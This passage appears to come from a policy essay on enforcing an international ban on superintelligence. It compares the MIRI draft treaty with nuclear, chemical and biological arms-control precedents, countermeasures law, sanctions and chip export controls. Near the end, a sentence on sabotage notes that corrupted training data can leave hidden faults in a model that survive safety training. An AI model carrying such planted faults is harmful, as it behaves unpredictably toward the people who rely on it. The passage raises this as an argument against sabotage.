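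China, Russia and Niger voted against. In a joint statement with Iran, China and Russia complained that the referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). They were right that this stage is political, because the board consists of governments. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The board expressed serious concern but did not rule South Korea non-compliant. Leniency was defensible because the amount was tiny and South Korea cooperated, but a state with fewer allies might not have received it.

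Finding the facts has become harder. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors do not know how much of it survives, because Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites. Its ambassador told the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency that safe access was "materially impossible" after the attacks. The board can still rule against Iran, since a state that refuses access breaches its agreement whether or not it is hiding anything. An AI treaty could likewise make it a violation to shut out inspectors or cut a monitoring cable, so that nobody would have to prove what the chips had computed.

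The chemical regime gives an accuser more help. Any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory. The Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The host can still keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. No party has ever requested such an inspection. Governments have worried that an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear a guilty state, and that the accused would retaliate with demands of its own.

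### What the Soviet Union hid

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that suspects a breach can only consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government began building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the convention. Biopreparat and Soviet military laboratories turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. By some estimates, the programme employed 60,000 people at its height.

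In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story plausible. The United States never took the case to the Security Council.

The Americans were right about Sverdlovsk, but they were not always reliable accusers. In 1981 they alleged that the "yellow rain" falling on villages in Southeast Asia contained toxins supplied by the Soviet Union. Meselson and others later found that the yellow spots contained mostly pollen and were probably bee droppings. A government that trusted neither superpower had no independent body to judge which accusation was sound.

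Insiders exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials confronted Moscow privately and visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied any weapons work and kept them out of some rooms. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then led a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military plant. Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s before any visits to the Russian military laboratories took place.

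An inspectorate might not have caught the Soviet germ weapons programme. UN inspectors in Iraq had much wider powers than any treaty gives, and they still needed four years to get an admission about germ weapons. But regular visits would have forced Soviet officials to explain their oversized fermenters to specialists, and given other governments better evidence than an American accusation.

Enforcers of a ban on AI research would depend on insiders in much the same way. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the nuclear regime does not protect informants from their own governments. Both versions of the MIRI draft therefore require parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and to treat gag clauses in employment contracts as void.

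Only one state has ever used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the inquiry. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The case against an inquiry was strong, since Russia had produced little evidence, but the United States could have vetoed a well-supported complaint too.

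### The Baruch Plan

American officials tried to remove the veto from arms control at the start of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system worked. Baruch wanted fixed penalties for listed offences, such as holding bomb material without a licence or seizing one of the authority's plants. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

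Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The commission approved the main American proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

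The veto was only part of the reason for the Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. But the clause on punishment gave him a respectable argument for refusing, because most UN members at the time voted with the United States and, without a veto, they would have judged the Soviet Union.

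The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch based his plan, had no clause on punishment by majority vote. It relied on warning instead. The authority's plants would stand in several countries, and a government that seized those on its soil would alert all the others. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, had helped to write the report. He thought Moscow would see Baruch's clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance for war against the Soviet Union. His objection still applies to any treaty that promises to punish a great power by majority vote, because the punishment would still mean war and the promise may keep the great power from signing.

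### The inquiry that moved to The Hague

In Syria, a Security Council veto ended the investigation into who had used chemical weapons. An OPCW team there could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint inquiry of the UN and the OPCW to name the perpetrators. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 it held the government responsible for releasing the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The United States had already struck a Syrian air base three days after the attack.

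Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry's mandate two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, and vetoed two further attempts in November, so the mandate lapsed. It objected that the investigators had never visited the town. They had stayed away because they judged a visit too dangerous, but they had matched chemical markers in the sarin to Syria's own stockpile.

Other governments then took the question of blame to the OPCW in The Hague, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. A new OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including some in 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia maintained that only the Security Council could assign blame, but the findings stood, and many governments relied on them.

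The states that moved the inquiry could not take the power to impose UN sanctions away from the Security Council. In February 2017, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks, and the Council never adopted any. A treaty on superintelligence could likewise keep fact-finding and rulings away from the veto by giving them to its own institutions, but sanctions that bind every state would still need the Council's approval.

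### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way to reverse the effect of the veto. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 and agreed to lift them in Resolution 2231. Under a mechanism in that resolution known as "snapback", any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto the new resolution to ensure that the sanctions returned, and no member could use a veto to block their return.

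Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to preserve the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. Afterwards the Russian delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Britain, France and Germany considered the sanctions to be back in force from 27 September.

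*Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), from the UN representatives of China, Iran and Russia, argues that the three European states had no standing to use the mechanism because they had stopped honouring the deal themselves and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. It also argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and that the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda with it. Iran's UN mission also cited a precedent from 2020, when the Council did not accept an American attempt to restore the sanctions because the United States had already left the deal.

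The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Europeans had never left the deal, and Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that believes Iran is in serious default. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is stronger. They had kept some of their national sanctions on Iran, and lawyers have long argued that a state may not claim rights under an agreement it is breaking. But the mechanism has no judge to weigh these arguments. The accuser's belief is enough to start the process, which makes it quick but also makes the result easy for the accused state's allies to reject.

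Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they have obstructed the people who would monitor them. They refuse to recognise the Council's committee on Iran, and the other members refuse to allocate the chairs of the Council's committees and working groups without including it. As a result, none of those bodies had a chair in the first half of 2026, the longest such gap since records of these appointments began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). When China held the Council's rotating presidency in May, it declined to circulate the Iran committee's report, so Colombia had to do so in June.

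On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions. The panel had never begun work, because the two countries had rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. France is considering how to ensure enforcement. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* mentions one option, a monitoring team outside the UN like the one governments set up after Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024.

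A World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot block it. The United States came to dislike the rulings and refused to approve new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear a case. Drafters of a technology ban who adopt the same voting rule therefore also need to protect appointments and budgets, for example by keeping inspectors and judges in office until their successors arrive.

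### Two councils for superintelligence

The two versions of the MIRI draft give the power to rule to very different bodies.

| | Book version | Report version |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive Council** | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| **Ordering a challenge inspection** | A majority | Every member must agree |
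| **Finding a violation** | A majority | Every member must agree |
| **Main fact-finders** | Inspectors employed by the treaty's agency | American and Chinese verification teams, which a technical body coordinates |
| **A council member that stands accused** | Has one vote in fifteen | Can block the decision |

In the report version, the United States could stop an inspection of an American data centre, and China could stop an inspection of a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they think both countries will insist on judging compliance for themselves, and because each would give up little autonomy under the arrangement. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. If one accused the other, both would at least have the same inspection records.

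Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint commission to discuss suspected violations but no judge to rule on them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was meant to track spacecraft, and the argument lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished and posed little immediate danger, but six years would be far too long to settle a dispute over a forbidden AI training run.

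A great power is less likely to accept the book version because it could produce a ruling against that power. The United States and China would each have to trust thirteen other governments not to vote with its rival, and the Soviet Union refused to extend that kind of trust in 1946. The report version is easier to negotiate and would work well against third countries as long as the United States and China agreed. It would fail if one of them accused the other, which is the dispute that matters most.

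The Chemical Weapons Convention favours an accuser more than either MIRI version does. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, while both MIRI versions require approval first. Both also let the inspected state approve the members of the inspection team. The agency would keep lists of inspectors whom governments had cleared in advance, but an uncooperative state could remove names from its list until no competent inspector was left. A simple fix would be to adopt the convention's rule for challenge inspections and limit how many names a state may remove.

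Both versions also allow any party with "credible evidence" to take Protective Actions without waiting for a ruling, and the council reviews them afterwards. In the report version, the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own strike had been unjustified. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for the council, but concede that no agreement can prevent a state from acting when it thinks it must.

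### Whether the deadlines are short enough

Those deadlines are the same in both versions. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical convention allows for an explanation. If the council then orders an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

Even if the council voted instantly, these steps could take six days. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would complete about a quarter of a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. With 20,000 chips, a run would reach five times the limit, and with a million, more than 250 times. An accuser can save time by requesting an inspection without waiting for an explanation, but 20,000 chips would still get most of the way to the limit in the 24 hours before the inspectors entered.

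To take an illustrative figure, if a superintelligence took 10²⁷ FLOP, a six-day procedure would still leave more than two weeks to stop a cluster of a million chips. The deadlines are therefore reasonable if governments keep to them and detect the run early. Past practice is not encouraging, since the inquiry into Khan Shaykhun took more than six months to name a culprit, and the IAEA's board took fifteen months just to forward its own ruling on Iran.

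Evidence could also be lost in the 24 hours before an inspection. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas the operator of a data centre can delete its logs in minutes and carry out a finished model on a portable drive. The draft allows officials to watch the site during the wait and to search people and vehicles as they leave, but someone could still send the model over a network. The chips would be much harder to move, so inspectors could at least prove that an undeclared cluster existed, which is itself a violation under the draft.

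A better answer to the time problem is to stop the run first and rule on it later. Courts routinely do this. The International Court of Justice can order a state to suspend disputed actions while a case is pending, and it held in 2001 that such orders are binding. The MIRI draft includes a power to pause monitored runs, which negotiators could extend to any large run that an inspector cannot account for. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a developer that had not broken the ban could resume where it had stopped and would lose only some days of computing. In the report version, however, either the United States or China could veto the order to pause.

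### Rulings that other states would accept

A small state that never joined the ban has not accepted the authority of the ban's council. The book version allows the council to ask non-parties for information, but they need not answer. A binding ruling would have to come from the Security Council, where American and Chinese agreement would not be enough, because Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. They might well let it pass, since all five permanent members voted to sanction North Korea in 2006, and a state with no powerful ally would have trouble finding a member willing to use its veto. If a member did veto the ruling, the parties could still publish their evidence and rule for themselves, but other governments would treat their ruling as the opinion of a coalition.

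A party that cheats in secret has agreed to inspections, so a ruling against it could rest on what international inspectors saw. Intelligence services can provide supporting evidence. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The photographs supported what the agency's own samples had suggested, and the board demanded access. When North Korea refused, the board ruled it non-compliant. An AI agency could use a tip about a hidden data centre in the same way. A ruling by the book version's council would probably convince more neutral states than one by the United States and China alone, and the council could still rule if one of the two tried to protect an ally, as Russia protected Syria.

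Sometimes the state that broke a ban also helps decide whether it was broken. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but the rule does not cover sanctions or force, and members have largely ignored it since the 1960s. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison. The organisation confirmed Britain's analysis but did not say who was responsible. Britain itself blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and more than twenty governments found the British case convincing enough to expel Russian diplomats.

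The OPCW has one advantage over the Security Council, which is that its members elect the whole Executive Council. In 2023 they voted Russia off it for the first time. The MIRI book version reserves seats for the Security Council's five permanent members, so voters could not remove the United States or China. The great powers would surely demand those seats. Negotiators could keep them and still bar an accused member from voting on its own case, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections.

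If a great power openly left the ban, there would be little to investigate beyond whether it had given a year's notice and surrendered its chips, as the treaty requires. In the report version, if it was one of the two founding members and they had added no others, only its chief rival would be left to judge. In the book version, fourteen other governments could still vote. The departing state would reject their ruling and could veto any attempt to enforce it through the Security Council. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply machines, materials and memory for AI chips, could more easily justify cutting off a customer after such a vote than after an accusation from Washington or Beijing.

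## What can be done to a violator without force

Once governments agree that a state has broken a ban, they can respond in many ways short of an attack. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that violates none of the responding state's own obligations, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid, and it needs no legal justification. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as cancelling landing rights that a treaty guarantees, and is excused only because the other state committed a breach first.

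| Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Lawful without justification |
| Loss of membership rights | Lawful if the organisation's rules provide for it; otherwise only as a countermeasure |
| Export controls | Lawful without justification unless a trade agreement forbids them |
| Sanctions | Depends on the measure: many import bans are retorsion, while grounding flights or freezing a state's assets may need the countermeasure defence |
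| Trade bans on non-parties | Lawful unless they break a trade agreement; not available as a countermeasure, since a non-party has not breached the ban |
| Seizure of cargo | Lawful in the seizing state's own ports; disputed at sea without the consent of the ship's flag state |
| Cyber sabotage | Disputed |

### The rules for countermeasures

Because strong states can easily abuse countermeasures, the International Law Commission (2001) set strict conditions on them in its articles on state responsibility. A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to make it stop and repair the damage. It may not use them to punish, so they must end once the violator complies, and they should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent steps, such as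 freezing assets that the violator could move. Countermeasures may never involve the threat or use of force, or breach fundamental human rights.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was more costly, but arbitrators accepted it because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Judges would probably allow severe measures against a project that endangered everyone, but only much milder ones against a state that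 filed a late report.

A state that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong. If a government froze another's assets over a suspected secret training run that turned out to be weather forecasting, it would itself have broken the law. A party also could not justify starting its own superintelligence project as a countermeasure, because countermeasures excuse only a failure to perform duties owed to the violator, and each party owes compliance with the ban to all the others.

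A treaty can replace these default rules. World Trade Organization members, for example, need the organisation's authorisation before they retaliate. The drafters of a ban could list permitted responses in advance, which would leave a violator less room to argue that a response is disproportionate.

### From publicity to seized cargo

Exposing a violation takes few resources and can rally governments that were waiting for proof, but it can also do harm. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of when American officials exposed nuclear violations and when they kept quiet, questions the usual view that publicity improves compliance. Kaplow (2014) finds that data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime support the theory that an institution's track record affects later compliance when each state's restraint depends on that of others. So a coalition that exposed a secret AI project and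 then did nothing might encourage imitators.

Losing membership rights hurts a state only if the rights are valuable. In 2007 the IAEA's board suspended more than 20 technical aid projects in Iran, which continued to enrich uranium. Members of an AI treaty would have more to lose if the treaty gave them shared access to computing power.

Governments have no general duty to sell to each other, so export controls usually count as retorsion. China challenged American controls on chip exports at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States invoked the security exception and argued that trade judges cannot review such decisions. The organisation has no working appeals body, so it is unlikely to settle the question soon.

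Customs officers can seize smuggled chips at their own airports and harbours. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it. Even when a search is lawful, the searchers may have no right to take the cargo, as with the North Korean missiles that Spanish forces found in 2002. In 2003, governments lawfully stopped a shipment of centrifuge parts to Libya when the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. Boarding a ship without the flag state's consent or a Security Council mandate would at best be a countermeasure against that state, which may not be the violator. Boarding by force might also violate the ban on the use of force. These problems matter less for AI chips, which are light and valuable enough to travel by air.

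### When a state is not directly injured

States injured by a treaty breach clearly may take countermeasures, and a secret superintelligence project would probably injure every party to a ban. For lesser breaches, most parties would have only a general interest in compliance, and lawyers disagree about whether that interest entitles them to take countermeasures.

The International Law Commission reviewed several cases in which states had acted without claiming an injury of their own. In 1998, for example, Britain stopped Yugoslav flights because of the repression in Kosovo. Its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, but the British government said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to that notice on "moral and political grounds". The Commission found such practice too sparse and ambiguous to establish a right to act in this way, and left the question open.

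Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, argues that the Commission missed most of the examples of third-party countermeasures that existed in 2001, and that practice has grown since. *Third-Party Countermeasures*, which defends the Commission's caution, argues that practice this ambiguous becomes law only if states believe that the law permits it. Governments rarely say so when they impose sanctions. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, also finds the evidence insufficient but sees support growing since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

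States have been more explicit about cyberattacks. In 2019 Estonia's president said states could take countermeasures to support a victim, and France rejected the idea a few months later, as Schack recounts. By the time Delerue wrote *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, ten more states had taken varying positions.

The sceptics have the stronger case on present law, since a practice becomes customary law only if states accept it as lawful. But a ban's text could entitle every party to respond to any serious breach, without waiting for custom to develop. That clause would apply only against parties, so other states could respond to a state that never joined only with retorsion, unless it had violated some other rule.

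### Why states keep their promises

Scholars disagree about how much punishment matters. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials follow the rules out of habit and a sense of obligation. When a state falls short, it has usually read an unclear clause in its own favour, lacked the staff or money to comply, or needed more time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, and sanctions would not have produced the data.

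Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high, but attribute it to treaties that demand little. The American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have without it. Deeper treaties need harsher punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster with depth than the benefits of cooperation do.

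They illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. If one cheats on an agreement to lower them, the other restores its high tariffs for some time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The example uses a discount factor δ of 0.95, which makes each period worth 5% less than the one before. If cooperation is worth *c* per period, losing it for ever costs a state

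c(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = cδ/(1 − δ) = 19c

Ending cooperation therefore cannot deter a state that expects to gain more than 19*c* by cheating. A government that expected lasting dominance from a superintelligence would value its gain at far more than that, and might also expect to escape the punishment.

The article's historical evidence is weaker than its logic. Downs and colleagues cite the United States, which built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons despite the 33,000-ton limit in the 1922 naval treaty. But another clause allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, and the Americans claimed that it applied. This looks like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice its announced weight, but Japan had left the treaty before construction began. Japan's oversized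 cruisers are better evidence of deliberate cheating.

A ban on superintelligence would be a shallow treaty for most countries. They have no leading AI laboratory to close and would mainly need help registering chips and training customs officers, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But for the United States and China, it would be among the deepest treaties ever signed, and Chayes and Chayes expect security treaties to require strict compliance because so much is at stake. The argument for enforcement therefore fits the leading AI states better, unless their governments come to believe that a superintelligence would destroy its makers, which would leave them little reason to cheat.

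### What sanctions did to nuclear programmes

Sanctions in general have a mixed record. Those that sought modest policy changes succeeded 16 times and failed 19 times between 1970 and 2014, according to figures in Cato Unbound. Such counts leave out governments that gave way before anyone imposed sanctions.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) combines statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that cut off aid to states seeking sensitive nuclear technology. Since then, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes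 between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed.

The threat of sanctions works mainly on states that depend on the United States for trade, aid or protection, because they have the most to lose. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, despite dangerous neighbours. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little left to lose. Sanctions therefore look ineffective if one counts only the cases in which governments imposed them.

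The decline has other possible explanations. Many states joined the NPT in the same period, and those that depended on the United States often had its military protection and so needed a bomb less. But South Korea and Taiwan already had close ties to the United States when they started their programmes, which suggests that protection alone was not enough. There is good evidence that credible threats helped, but it does not show how much.

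For an AI ban, this favours announcing penalties before anyone starts a forbidden project and making clear how a violator can get them lifted. Miller (2019) argues that relief must come promptly and make a real difference if sanctions are to remain useful. A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to stop its programme. Iran's experience gives governments grounds to doubt that compliance will bring lasting relief. The United States lifted sanctions under the 2015 deal but reimposed them in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

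### Trade bans and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of trade pressure on countries outside a treaty. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party that could prove it was following the rules was exempt from the bans, which helped Taiwan because it could not join.

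South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it faced losing export markets and joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. China and India joined at about the same time, after the parties had set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. The trade bans probably helped to bring in exporters, but the fund mattered too.

Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the treaty largely formalized cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway, and that most of the early reductions came before ratification. If so, the trade bans were enough to get countries to join a fairly cheap agreement, but similar bans might not be enough for an expensive one.

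The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, and decided this was impractical. An AI ban would have the same difficulty, because customs officers can find chips in a shipment but cannot tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a product.

### Sabotage by computer

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The aim was to slow Iranian enrichment without bombing the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. But Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched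 uranium kept growing. American officials privately claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, which many outside experts doubted.

The legal status of Stuxnet remains unsettled. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of international law and cyber operations, considers it a use of force, but no state has said so. Even if it fell short of force, it would be hard to defend as a countermeasure, because it destroyed equipment permanently and infected computers in countries that had done nothing wrong.

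Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider the same kind of operation against AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, where they discuss the United States' rivalry with China. They conclude that China's AI research is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack or to break any rule that would justify countermeasures. But they think the United States could lawfully corrupt the data behind that research, because this would probably not count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced China on a matter it is entitled to decide for itself.

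A state that had joined a ban on building superintelligence would no longer be free to decide the matter alone, and its breach would allow countermeasures, possibly including some forms of sabotage. A state that had not joined would still be free to choose, so sabotage meant to overrule its decision would look much more like unlawful intervention.

States also disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network is unlawful in itself. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three camps. France and the African Union's 55 members treat any unauthorised access by a state as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western states treat it as a violation only if it causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with government work. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty applies in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position. The first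 two groups would consider shutting down a foreign data centre a violation that needs a justification, but only the first would consider copying a model's weights a violation.

Britain and the United States have kept their freedom to operate in other countries' networks, but Kurosaki points out that this position also leaves them without a clear legal complaint when someone attacks their own AI systems. If they sabotaged a suspected violator and called it lawful, they would find it hard to object when others did the same to them.

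Giving notice would ruin a covert operation, but the exception for urgent measures may apply, and Dias considers the existing rules flexible enough for rapid and secret responses. The practical objections are more serious. A developer can often repair its systems and resume training from a saved copy. Corrupting the data would be worse, because hidden faults can survive safety training. The saboteur might leave its rival with a powerful model whose behavior neither side could predict, which is the danger a ban is supposed to prevent.

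### The leverage in the chip supply

Export controls suit AI unusually well because so few companies make the essential equipment. Scher and colleagues propose combining controls on chips and chipmaking inputs with sanctions and visa bans. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together deny a violator most of the world's supply of advanced chips, and none of them would ordinarily have to justify doing so as a countermeasure.

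Controls on physical chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from data centres abroad. A US rule of November 2026 extends the controls to this remote access. Cutting off rented computing works faster than a hardware embargo, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes, while an embargo does not switch off chips that a violator already owns.

Smuggling weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Even 10,000 H100s would fill ten clusters of 1,000, each able to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in just over three weeks. A worldwide ban would make smuggling harder because China would also have to search for undeclared chips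 on its own territory.

The leverage also shrinks as China learns to make its own chips. If Chinese factories met half of the country's needs, a complete embargo would threaten only the other half, and stockpiles would reduce the effect for several years. Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Scher and colleagues warn that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

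Miller's findings also suggest that the United States has less left to threaten China with, because it already withholds many of its best chips. It could offer to restore supplies in return for compliance and cut them off again after a breach. That would rebuild some of the dependence that makes threats work, but China would have to believe that the chips would keep coming as long as it complied.

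A small state outside the ban is the easiest to pressure, because it depends on imported chips and its suppliers can refuse to sell without accusing it of anything. A party that cheats in secret may have bought its chips before anyone notices, and sanctions have a poor record against programmes already under way. A great power that leaves openly would depend least on imports. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to surrender its hardware. If the great power refused, the remaining parties could lawfully take countermeasures, but its existing data centres would keep working while the sanctions took effect.

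## When international law permits force against a violator

A government that breaks an arms control treaty is still protected by the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The other parties may demand compliance, suspend the treaty or take countermeasures, but countermeasures may not involve force. States sometimes plead necessity to excuse an unlawful act, arguing that they had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, points out that this plea does not cover military intervention either. An attack on a forbidden laboratory is lawful only if the violator's government consents, the Security Council has authorised it, or the attacker is acting in self-defence. Otherwise the attack breaches the Charter, and the violator may lawfully defend itself.

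### Security Council authorisation

Before the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, it must determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat to the peace doesn't have to involve armed force or a treaty violation. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was a threat to international peace. It could reach the same finding about a superintelligence project, even in a country that had never joined a ban. Article 41 then allows sanctions. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers that sanctions would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, so it doesn't have to try sanctions first.

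The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal under standing agreements, but no member ever signed one. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". In November 1990, it authorised them to do so if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January. It has never authorised force simply to stop a state from developing a weapon. When it responded to North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, it expressly limited itself to measures under Article 41.

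The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq's breach of its disarmament obligations had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. The Council had made the 1991 ceasefire conditional on disarmament, and in November 2002 it found Iraq in "material breach" and warned of "serious consequences". Most governments and lawyers rejected the argument because the Council had not left the next decision to individual members. When China, France and Russia voted for the 2002 resolution, they declared that it excluded any automatic use of force. If states want the Council to back an AI ban with force, the resolution will have to authorise force explicitly and name who decides that a violation has occurred.

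### Armed attack and imminence

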